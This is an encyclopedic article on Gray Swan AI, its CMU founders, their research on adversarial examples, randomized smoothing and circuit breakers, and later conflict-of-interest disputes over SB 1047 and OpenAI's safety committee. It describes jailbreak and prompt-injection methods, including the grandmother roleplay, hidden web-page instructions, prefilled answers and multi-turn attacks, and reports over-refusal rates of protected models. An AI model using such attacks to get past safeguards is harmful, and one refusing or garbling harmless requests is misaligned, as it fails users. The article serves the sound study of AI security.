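# The founding of Gray Swan AI and its origins at Carnegie Mellon University

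## The founders and their research at Carnegie Mellon

Gray Swan AI is a company in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, that tests artificial intelligence (AI) models for security weaknesses and sells software to protect them. It grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) by two professors, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, and a doctoral student they both advised, Andy Zou. It launched publicly in July 2024. Its customers are frontier labs (companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that develop the most capable models) and businesses that build their own products on those models. On its leadership page, *Research-First AI Security*, the company says its mission is to "empower the world to use AI safely and securely".

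The name plays on "black swan", the usual term for a disaster that nobody foresaw. Kolter explained in June 2026 on the Latent Space podcast episode *Red-Teaming after Mythos* that a gray swan is an unlikely event that people can still see coming. He and Fredrikson had in mind a large public breach caused by an attack on an AI system. Kolter expected one to happen and thought it would shock no one.

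On the podcast, both founders distinguished their business from ordinary cybersecurity. AI can find vulnerabilities in other software, but Gray Swan deals with vulnerabilities in AI itself. One of these is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?*, an April 2025 article by Zou and Jason Hausenloy in AI Frontiers, gives a well-known example in which a user asks the model to play a grandmother telling a story about how to make methamphetamine. For a long time, models often complied. Another vulnerability is prompt injection, where the victim is usually the user. An outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, to make the system act against the wishes of its user or operator. A coding assistant runs this risk every time it fetches text from the internet. Gray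 Swan looks for such weaknesses by red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission.

### The founders

Fredrikson, the chief executive, came to the subject from security and privacy. OODA Loop's *The Challenges of and Defending Against Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) credits him and his co-authors with illustrating model inversion, an attack that uses a model's outputs to recover information about the data behind it. If that data consists of medical records or photographs of faces, the attack exposes some private information without anyone breaking into a database. ScholarLink's *Dr. Matt Fredrikson*, an online directory entry, lists a 2015 doctorate from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. By 2023 he was an associate professor at CMU.

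According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Zico Kolter*, Kolter finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2010, spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at MIT and then joined CMU, where he now heads the Machine Learning Department. The university credits him with the first methods for building deep-learning models with guaranteed robustness. Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it fail. Zou earned bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of California, Berkeley, then moved to CMU for a doctorate. Zou's personal page lists Kolter and Fredrikson as advisers and AI safety as the field of interest.

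Sources disagree about who founded the company. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the announcement of a funding round in May 2026, names only Fredrikson and Kolter, as does *Gray Swan AI Founders Talk AI Agents, Workflows and Security* (Russo and Kersting), an interview for the Pittsburgh Technology Council. *Andy Zou* (AI Frontiers), the author biography accompanying the April 2025 article, lists Zou as a co-founder and the chief technology officer. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, was also a co-founder at the launch.

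Zou's current role is unclear. The biography is the most recent source that states it, but the company's leadership page lists four executives and Zou is not among them. That page may not include everyone in leadership, and Zou was still publishing on prompt injection in March 2026. The company calls Kolter its Chief Scientist, while his own site lists him as Chief Technical Advisor. None of these pages gives a founding date.

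### Adversarial examples

Long before chatbots, the founders worked on adversarial examples in programs that recognise pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Zou and Hausenloy give the example of a photograph of an orange, which a model may label as a banana after someone changes a few pixels.

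The weakness follows from the way such models learn. An image classifier, which assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, is typically a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates which way to adjust each number to reduce the network's error, then adjusts them all slightly. An attacker can run the same calculation on the picture instead, to find which way to adjust each pixel to increase the error. Changing thousands of pixels this way, each by too little to notice, can change the label.

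In March 2020 CERT/CC, a security centre at CMU's Software Engineering Institute, issued a public notice about this problem. It treated the problem as a flaw in the learning method, and so in every product that uses the method. Given a trained network f and an input x, an attacker can find another input x′ that differs from x by less than some small amount ε but gets a different label. The attacker can often choose that label. Researchers had fooled face recognition with specially made eyeglass frames, and in 2019 others had used stickers on the road of a closed course to make a Tesla change lanes. Attacks took from seconds to weeks of computing time.

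CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. It mainly recommended adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. This makes attacks much harder to find but does not prove that none remain.

Fredrikson was working on the same weakness at the time. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* describes a 2020 study in which he and colleagues from the university's CyLab security institute and the Software Engineering Institute altered how classifiers labelled images by making minor changes to them. He also helped lead a longer project with Lujo Bauer of CMU and Mike Reiter of the University of North Carolina. According to CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), the project aimed to measure how easily an attacker could evade a classifier by practical,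 inconspicuous means, and to design networks that resist such attacks. The eyeglass frames show why the first aim matters in practice, since someone standing in front of a camera can put on glasses but cannot edit the camera's pixels.

### Randomized smoothing

Defences against adversarial examples had a poor record by the late 2010s. Researchers would propose a defence and show that it withstood known attacks, and then someone else would break it with a stronger one. Some groups therefore looked for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Kolter and his student Eric Wong published one in 2018. However, methods that certify a neural network directly did not yet work on networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

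Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got round this by leaving the network unchanged and certifying a second classifier built on top of it. The method works with any classifier f. It makes many copies of a picture x and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel of each copy. f labels each copy, and the "smoothed" classifier, g, returns the most common label. If an attacker changes x slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts slightly and still mostly overlaps the original one, so a label with a large enough lead remains the most common.

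How far the attacker can go depends on the size of the lead. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer of g cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here R is the certified radius, measured as the ℓ2 distance between two pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the bell curve. pA is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, the middle of the curve, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the point with 90% of the area under the curve to its left.

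Suppose the noise level is 0.5, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "orange" and 10% "banana". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. Multiplying their difference, 2.56, by 0.25 gives an R of about 0.64. An attacker limited to changes smaller than R could change a hundred pixels by about 16 steps each on the usual 255-step scale, and g would still output "orange". If the split were 99% to 1%, R would grow to about 1.16.

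The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits the observed votes. For two labels, this classifier divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the attack. If the attacker moves the picture a distance d towards that boundary, the share of votes for the right label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ turns a position back into a probability. In the example, the share reaches exactly one half when d is 0.64. Every other classifier with the same votes does at least as well, so the guarantee holds regardless of how the network works internally.

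Two other groups had already proposed smoothing and proved guarantees for it, but with smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from the vote shares alone.

In practice nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. On ImageNet the researchers used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to put a lower bound on its probability, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. They also trained the network on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones classifies noisy copies poorly. On a sample of 500 test images, the resulting classifier gave the right label, certified at a radius of 0.5, for 49%. The best results at larger radii were 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3.

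Those numbers were the best anyone had achieved on ImageNet, but they were still low. Adding more noise gives a larger radius but reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The classifier behind the 49% figure correctly classified 67% of them, and the one behind the 12% figure only 44%. Certifying a single image took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without certifying it took 0.15 seconds using 100 copies of the image, but with so few copies the vote was sometimes too close to decide, and the method gave no answer 12% of the time.

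The guarantee also has limits. It covers only g, and the original network f is as easy to fool as before. It means that g's answer stays constant, not that it is correct, so g's answer can be certified even when it mistakes an orange for a banana. An attacker who stays inside the radius may still be able to bring the vote so close to a tie that the system gives no answer. The guarantee covers only changes that are small by the chosen measure of distance. Tilting a photograph by a few degrees makes little difference to a human viewer, but it alters nearly every pixel and can easily exceed the radius.

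### From images to chatbots

This last limit is the main reason the method does not carry over easily to chatbots. Another obstacle is that there is no obvious way to add a little bell-curve noise to a word, as there is with a pixel, but mathematicians can work around that. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee that allows other kinds of noise, each with a suitable measure of distance. Choosing that measure is harder. Someone who doctors a photograph usually wants it to look unchanged, so "small changes to pixels" describes the threat fairly well. But someone jailbreaking a chatbot has no reason to keep the changes small. They can add three paragraphs, and a proof that covers a handful of altered words would not apply.

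Smoothing is also hard to apply to chatbots because it takes a vote among fixed labels, while a chatbot writes free text, and two refusals rarely match word for word. A developer would first need another program to sort the answers into refusals and compliance, and an attacker might fool that program too. Generating thousands of answers to every question would also take a lot of computing.

When chatbots came into wide use, the best guarantees from a decade of work on images did not protect them, but the attacks carried over rather well. In July 2023 Fredrikson, Kolter, Zou and Zifan Wang, a CMU alumnus, published an attack that got a range of chatbots to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. According to the university, the group had been working on an openly available model from Meta. While they were discussing the result, Wang tried the same attack on ChatGPT, a much larger system,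 and the group was surprised that it worked. Fredrikson said the group had never planned to break into companies' closed models.

Fredrikson said that "we simply don't have a convincing way to stop this from happening", and Kolter told the *New York Times* that there was no obvious solution. Neither was mainly worried about what a chatbot might say. Fredrikson thought the direct harm from objectionable text was perhaps not especially severe. He worried more that such models would one day run autonomous systems without human supervision, and that an attacker could then control what the models did as well as what they said.

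In the 2026 funding announcement, Link writes that Fredrikson and Kolter built Gray Swan to close the gap between the problems their research had uncovered and the products customers could buy to address them. Fredrikson gave a similar account on Latent Space, tracing the company to more than a decade of research at CMU on how deep-learning systems fail. Kolter added a commercial argument that a single weakness can expose many people because they rely on the same few models, and that a separate security industry often grows up beside a new computing platform.

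These are recollections from 2026, two years after the launch, and one comes from a document written to announce an investment. They fit what Fredrikson said in 2023, before the company's public launch, but he described the next step then as working out how to fix the models, and the university's account does not mention a business. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* lists the 2023 attack among the company's own research, although the university had announced it a year before the launch as the work of CMU and the Center for AI Safety. The founders had also not solved the problem by the time they were selling protection against it. Zou and Hausenloy wrote in 2025 that perfect robustness was out of reach and might prove impossible, and in 2026 Kolter still described the company's subject as an unsolved research problem.

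## Circuit breakers, the first defence published under the company's name

In June 2024, a month before Gray Swan's public launch, its founders released a defence against the kind of attack they had published the previous summer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) described a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful output. Fredrikson had said in 2023 that there was no convincing way to stop such attacks. He and his co-authors called their results the "first convincing demonstration" that a developer could make a language model far less harmful without making it much less capable.

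In the final version of the circuit breakers paper, from July 2024, nine of the ten authors list Gray Swan AI as an affiliation, and five of them list nothing else. Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson also list CMU. Zou and Hendrycks also list the Center for AI Safety, which is Long Phan's only affiliation. According to the footnotes, Zou and Fredrikson did the work while at Gray Swan, and Kolter did his in an advising capacity. That fits the advisory title on Kolter's own site better than the title the company now gives him. Gray Swan evidently had researchers beyond its founders by the time it launched, although an affiliation does not show who was on the payroll.

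On the company's website, Zou and colleagues present the method as an answer to "our attack from last July". In the appendices there, they call it "short circuiting", apparently an earlier name. The paper later appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

### How the method works

Developers usually make a chatbot safe by training it to refuse harmful requests. The model can still write the harmful answer, so an attacker who gets past the refusal gets the answer. Adversarial training, which CERT/CC had recommended for image classifiers, often fails against new attacks.

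Zou and colleagues focused on the output instead. People can word a jailbreak in countless ways, but every successful one ends with the model writing harmful text. If training disrupts that process, developers do not have to foresee the wording, and it does not matter how much of the prompt an attacker changes, which had been the main obstacle to using randomized smoothing on chatbots.

The process takes place in the model's internal representations. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which revises the numbers using the surrounding text. The list at each layer is the model's representation of the token at that point. Llama-3-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow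 in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

Training uses two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful text, which the researchers generated with a language model that had no safety training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama-3 already refused most harmful requests, so the requests alone would not bring out the representations that the researchers wanted to disrupt. For some examples, they deleted the request and kept only the harmful answer. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests.

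For harmful text, training tries to reduce a "rerouting loss". If a is the original model's representation of a token and b is the new model's, the loss is

ReLU((a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each arrow has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the new representation still points almost the same way as the old one. If b is (4, −3) instead, the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is also 0.

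ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Without it, training would keep pushing the new representation past the right angle until it pointed the opposite way. Zou and colleagues chose the right angle to make the new representation as useless as possible for producing the harmful answer. They also tried pushing representations towards random directions. On Llama-3, two of the three versions of this approach failed to train properly, and the third gave weaker protection.

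For ordinary text, training is designed to reduce a "retain loss", ‖a − b‖, which is the same ℓ2 distance that Cohen and colleagues used to compare pictures. A representation that stays at (3, 4) has a loss of zero, while one that moves from there to (4, 3) has a loss of √2, or about 1.41.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two, and the weights change during training. At step t out of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T, where α is a constant. For Llama-3, with α set to 10, the first weight falls from 10 to 5 as the second rises from 0 to 5. Training therefore starts by breaking the harmful representations and then pays more and more attention to keeping the ordinary ones intact. (The algorithm printed in the paper has the two weights the other way round, but the appendix describes this order.)

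The researchers kept the model's original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. Training took 150 steps, which ran in 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. When attacked, the finished model often starts a harmful answer but then produces meaningless text before revealing anything useful.

### The results in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the method with HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests that Zou, Phan and Hendrycks had helped build. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the model break its rules. They measured quality with MT-Bench, which scores a chatbot's answers out of 10. They also tested Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combined circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations.

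| Test | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no attack | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Automatically evolved jailbreaks (AutoDAN) | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AI-written jailbreaks reused from another model (TAP-T) | 17.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| AI-written jailbreaks refined on the target (PAIR) | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
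| The founders' 2023 attack (GCG) | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Requests in other languages | 19.3% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Attacker alters the input's numerical form | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Attacker alters internal representations | 91.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| **Average attack success rate** | **38.1%** | **3.8%** | **0.8%** |
| **MT-Bench score** | **8.05** | **8.00** | **8.21** |

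On Mistral-7B, an open model with weaker safety training, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 9.8%, while the MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 7.53. A Mistral model that other researchers had adversarially trained against GCG averaged 31.7%. It resisted GCG better than the model with circuit breakers (7.8% against 11.2%) but did much worse against most other attacks. It also scored lower on MT-Bench, at 6.00. Its training differed in other ways too, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

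The researchers said Cygnet reduced harmful output roughly a hundredfold, though the averages give a factor of just under 50. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama-3 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, 71.9 against 68.8. Circuit breakers alone probably did not cause that gain, since the model with only circuit breakers scored 68.3.

Even these tests showed a trade-off between safety and usefulness. When the researchers left refusals out of the retain set, average attack success over six of the tests fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the MT-Bench score dropped from 8.0 to 7.7. The model with circuit breakers also refused more harmless requests than the original Llama-3. On 500 real requests from chatbot users, it refused 6.2%, while the original refused 2.2%. Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time, refused 20.6%.

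The team also tested circuit breakers against doctored images, which the founders had studied earlier. They added circuit breakers to a model that takes both images and text, then altered each pixel by up to 32 steps on the 255-step scale to make the model comply with harmful requests. Compliance was 91.0% without circuit breakers and 14.3% with them. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that this did not solve the original problem of adversarial examples. An attacker could still make a model call an orange a banana, because neither label is harmful and a circuit breaker would have nothing to interrupt.

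In another test, they gave Llama-3 tools, such as one for sending email, and 100 requests to misuse them. It complied with 58% of the requests before the change and 8% after. When the attacker could force the model to begin its reply by calling a tool, the figures were 82% and 14%.

The researchers also tried leaving the model unchanged and attaching a small classifier that read its representations and stopped the reply at signs of harm. On five of the Llama-3 tests, the better of two such monitors cut the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The monitors had an easier test because the attackers did not know about them. Zou and colleagues called filters that check a model's input and output text cumbersome and often vulnerable. Gray Swan's later product Cygnal is a filter of that general kind.

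### How the method has held up

Unlike randomized smoothing, circuit breakers come with no mathematical guarantee. The 2024 figures cover only a few models and a particular set of attacks. In July 2024 two other researchers, Schwinn and Geisler, replied that a stronger attack, which altered the input's numerical form, had succeeded 100% of the time, so the paper may have overestimated the method's robustness.

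That test gives the attacker more power than most attackers have. Someone typing into a chatbot can send only text, and the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers. In the stronger test, the attacker must run the model on their own computer and feeds in numbers directly, which need not correspond to any text. Zou and colleagues had included a weaker version as a stand-in for the worst case, while calling it unrealistically strong. The 100% figure undercuts the paper's larger claim that circuit breakers remove a model's *ability* to produce harmful output, but it doesn't measure how often a company's customers could jailbreak a chatbot by typing.

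Attacks that need only typed text are a better guide to what an outsider can do. Four of the 2024 tests clearly used such attacks: hand-written jailbreaks, requests in other languages and the two kinds of AI-written jailbreak. On those four, circuit breakers cut average success against Llama-3 from 15.9% to 3.3%, a smaller improvement than the headline average suggests. The paper focused on single messages, however. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that automated attacks spread over a whole conversation succeeded 54.2% of the time against the same protected model. An AI grader scored those attacks, and it did not always agree with the researchers.

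Results against such attacks vary. *X-Boundary* (2025) compares several defences against a different multi-turn attack. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers tied with the paper's own method for the lowest attack success rate, but they made the model refuse harmless requests about 20 percentage points more often than that method did.

In September 2026, *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues) found a more serious drawback. It tested 2,000 prompts produced with GCG, 100 from each of 20 models, on protected versions of Llama-3 and Mistral. None worked on Llama-3, and about 1% worked on Mistral. It then tested harmless requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark designed to catch models that refuse too much. The protected Llama-3 gave garbled answers to 77% of them, and the protected Mistral to 22%. A garbled answer does not count as a refusal, so by the usual measure Llama-3's over-refusal had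 fallen by 48.6 points.

This is hard to reconcile with the 6.2% refusal rate from 2024, especially as Zou and colleagues had also checked for garbled text. The choice of requests probably explains much of the gap. Most chatbot requests are unrelated to the topics that circuit breakers target, while OR-Bench consists of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. The protected Llama-3 lost only 0.18 points on MT-Bench in the 2026 retest, so a developer who relied on that score could easily have missed the damage. Wertheizer and colleagues had a reason to look for such faults because they were presenting a rival defence, but they conceded that attacks on the input's numerical form could get past theirs too.

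Open models are harder to protect because anyone who downloads one can continue training it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, used circuit breaking to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. It cited earlier work that had ranked circuit breaking as the best available method for resisting this kind of tampering. In the study's own tests, the protection wore off quickly, even when the further training used only harmless text. Models trained from the start on data with the relevant documents filtered out resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the dangerous subject.

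A filtered model could still use hazardous information pasted into its prompt, and circuit breaking made that harder. However, an attacker who combined further training with pasted information defeated every defence in the study.

Researchers were still using circuit breakers as a baseline in November 2026. *TraceRouter++* (2026) reports that they blocked an average of 90.6% of attacks on Mistral-7B across five attack types, compared with 6.6% for the unprotected model. The other 9.4% succeeded, close to the 9.8% in 2024, although the two sets of attacks differ. Mistral-7B was already a small model in 2024, and neither figure shows how well the method would work on the much more capable models that frontier labs now sell.

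## The 2024 launch and the founders' outside roles

Gray Swan came out of stealth on 16 July 2024 with two products, the automated red-teaming tool Shade and the hardened language model Cygnet, which the founders had tested in the circuit breakers paper a month earlier. In its launch entry on *Latest News*, the company said its tools were "revolutionizing" the way developers assess and reduce AI risk.

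By the end of that week, critics were accusing Hendrycks of promoting a law that could bring the new company business. In August OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board, which raised a separate question about a conflict of interest, because Gray Swan works for OpenAI.

### Contracts with the UK government

Gray Swan was doing paid work for the British government under its own name about six months before its public launch. On 19 July, Pirate Wires (2024), a news site covering technology and politics, reported that the company had won a UK contract worth about £129,000. Contracts Finder (2024), the British government's procurement site, lists the value as £128,770. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology awarded the contract without a competition on 15 January 2024, and the work ran from 29 January to 25 March. It covered safeguards for AI models and ways to measure "offensive cyber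 capability", meaning how much a model can help with hacking.

A second notice on Contracts Finder records a larger contract, worth £440,000, for June to October 2024. It lists the supplier as "Grey Swan Security Inc", with an address in Delaware. Part of the job was to write private capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden item. The rest was a set of tests of how easily an attacker can get past the safeguards of a language model with access to outside tools. The supplier is probably the same company, because the subject closely matches that of the January contract, but the spelling differs and the notice does not connect the two. If so, the two contracts came to £568,770.

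### Hendrycks and California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of powerful AI models to adopt safeguards against "critical harms" (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024). It would also have placed duties on companies that supply the computing power to train such models and set up a state body to oversee their development. Nguyễn, in *California is eyeing legislation that would make AI firms ensure their systems…* (2024), gave the examples of an AI system that wipes out the electric grid and one that helps build chemical weapons.

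The bill's audit requirement mattered most in the argument about Gray Swan. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026 to check their compliance with the bill.

Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, and Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein in technology*, called him one of the chief backers of SB 1047. In California, outside groups can co-sponsor a bill and help draft it, but the legislator who introduces it remains its author. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported SB 1047 and drew on anonymous sources among its supporters, names three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. Pirate Wires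 instead names the Center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

On a podcast in May 2024, Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, described the fund's part in the bill. The Center had set up the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help, and a charity like the Center could do only limited policy work. Wiener then asked the fund and the other co-sponsors to help turn a statement of intent into a full bill. Calvin said they gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Pirate Wires concluded that the fund had written the bill "in all but name". Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, said only that Hendrycks had played a big role in drafting it. Hendrycks also campaigned publicly for the bill and testified in its favour before a legislative committee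 on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan's launch.

Pirate Wires argued on 19 July that this could be a significant conflict of interest. The bill would create demand for companies that assess AI models, and Hendrycks, who had co-founded one while working for the bill, might profit from that demand. The article also raised a concern about the power Gray Swan would have if its tools became the accepted way to judge whether a model was safe, because the company would in effect set the standard for the tests it sold.

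Hendrycks had answered similar suggestions online two days earlier. He said the audits in SB 1047 were like those an accounting firm such as PricewaterhouseCoopers performs, in which the auditor asks "did you actually do the stuff you said you did" and does not judge whether the testing was good enough. He also said that Gray Swan did not intend to offer the audits the bill required, and that as an adviser he took no part in any such work.

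Pirate Wires called these replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". It argued that an auditor of that kind still needs data to check, which a tool like Shade could supply, so Gray Swan could gain from the bill without auditing anyone. It also noted that having no plan to sell audits is not a promise never to sell them, and that the company's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", not simply as an adviser.

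The encyclopedia describes an audit of compliance with the bill, which supports Hendrycks on what the audits were. But Pirate Wires had a fair point about testing. A law that makes developers guard against dangerous uses gives them a reason to pay for tests, and some of that money might have gone to Gray Swan. It might equally have gone to competitors or the developers' own staff, and nothing in the published descriptions of the bill favours one supplier. Pirate Wires also had to correct its first version, which wrongly said that the new state agency could designate the auditors. That error made the charge look stronger than it was, because the agency could have used such a power to favour a company with friends in government.

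The article's argument about the UK contract was weaker. It suggested that the work put Gray Swan close enough to regulators to sponsor a similar law in Britain and then profit from it, but the official record shows only a short research contract with the science department.

### The company's statement and the divestment

The company responded on 25 July with *Gray Swan's Statement on SB-1047 and Our Founding Team* (2024). It said it held no position on the bill, although employees were free to express their own views. It also said that it was not an AI compliance auditor and would not become one, that it would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements, and that its business model did not depend on the bill. It added that Hendrycks had decided to give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid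 adviser.

Despite its title, the statement describes Hendrycks only as "one of our advisors". The website had listed him as both co-founder and adviser the week before, so the description was accurate but omitted the co-founder role, which critics were objecting to.

Once Hendrycks had given up his shares and any pay, he could no longer profit directly if the bill brought Gray Swan customers, which dealt with the most specific part of the charge. But he had held a stake while working on the bill. He also remained an adviser to the company, so the concern about influence over standards remained. The other founders could still have gained if the law had increased demand for testing. The company's promises covered audits, but not whether developers might use Shade for the testing that an auditor would later check.

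The size of the stake is also unclear. Gray Swan's statement does not give its value, its recipient or the date of the transfer. Astral Codex Ten first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity, then explained in a footnote that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less. The larger figure was for equity that Hendrycks says he turned down at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which he also advised. In November 2024, Goldman reported that Hendrycks had become an adviser to the data-labelling company Scale AI on similar terms, for $12 a year and no equity.

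SB 1047 passed the State Assembly 49 to 15 and the State Senate 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The audit requirement never took effect, so it is unknown whether it would have brought Gray Swan any business.

According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic came to support it after the legislature adopted some of its suggestions. In October 2024 Gray Swan named both OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models it was helping to protect. Gray Swan may also have stayed neutral to avoid disagreeing with one of them, though it did not give this reason.

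### Kolter and OpenAI's safety committee

On 8 August 2024, two weeks after Gray Swan's statement, OpenAI (2024) announced that Kolter was joining its board of directors and the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had created the committee in May to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. Fortune (2024) reported that two prominent members of OpenAI's safety staff, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left, and that Leike had accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". The committee's first members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so he was helping to oversee his own management.

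OpenAI disclosed Kolter's connection with Gray Swan from the start. Its announcement describes him as the current Chief Technical Advisor of "a startup specializing in AI safety and security", and Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*, gives the same title. Neither announcement mentions that he co-founded the company, that it worked for OpenAI, or whether he would recuse himself from decisions affecting Gray Swan. Kolter's speaker biography for a 2025 conference held by the software company Datadog lists him as both chair of the committee and a co-founder of Gray Swan.

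Kolter told the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, in a story that The Bradford Era also ran as *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024), that larger AI systems would need "more and more automated ways to assess their safety". Shade is one such product, but Kolter had been working on automated attacks at CMU well before Gray Swan was founded. OpenAI cited his research as its reason for appointing him.

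Kolter became chair of the committee in 2024, and Altman left it the same year. The position gained importance in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by its nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions under which the state would not object to the reorganisation. It confirms that the committee can demand safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It names Kolter as chair and keeps the chair off the for-profit company's board, though he may attend its meetings as an observer.

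O'Brien (2025) reported that Kolter would not say whether OpenAI's four-member safety committee, which he leads, had ever stopped or changed a release. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. He said several other releases had slipped because the committee wanted more information before its final review.

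Kolter's two roles overlap because the committee judges whether OpenAI's models are safe enough to release, and Gray Swan earns money by testing models for OpenAI and its competitors. If Gray Swan's findings reach the committee, he may be weighing evidence from a company he helped found. The critics also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the for-profit company. Without such staff, a committee of part-time directors would have to rely heavily on information from OpenAI and its outside testers.

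Even so, it is unclear how Kolter's interest in Gray Swan would influence him. The company benefits when AI developers want more testing, which would favour caution, but also when OpenAI remains a satisfied customer, which could favour leniency. The public documents do not show whether the committee receives Gray Swan's results or whether Kolter has any say in OpenAI's choice of testers.

In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the nonprofit reports that its directors must disclose potential conflicts and complete a disclosure form every year. The board's Audit Committee oversees the process. The nonprofit counted eight of its nine voting directors as independent at the end of that year. It reported no business transactions above the form's disclosure threshold with directors or with companies in which they held at least 35%. That answer covers only the nonprofit,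 so it gives little information about any contract between Gray Swan and the for-profit companies that build OpenAI's models. According to the return, related OpenAI companies paid Kolter $53,494 for his work as a director in 2024.

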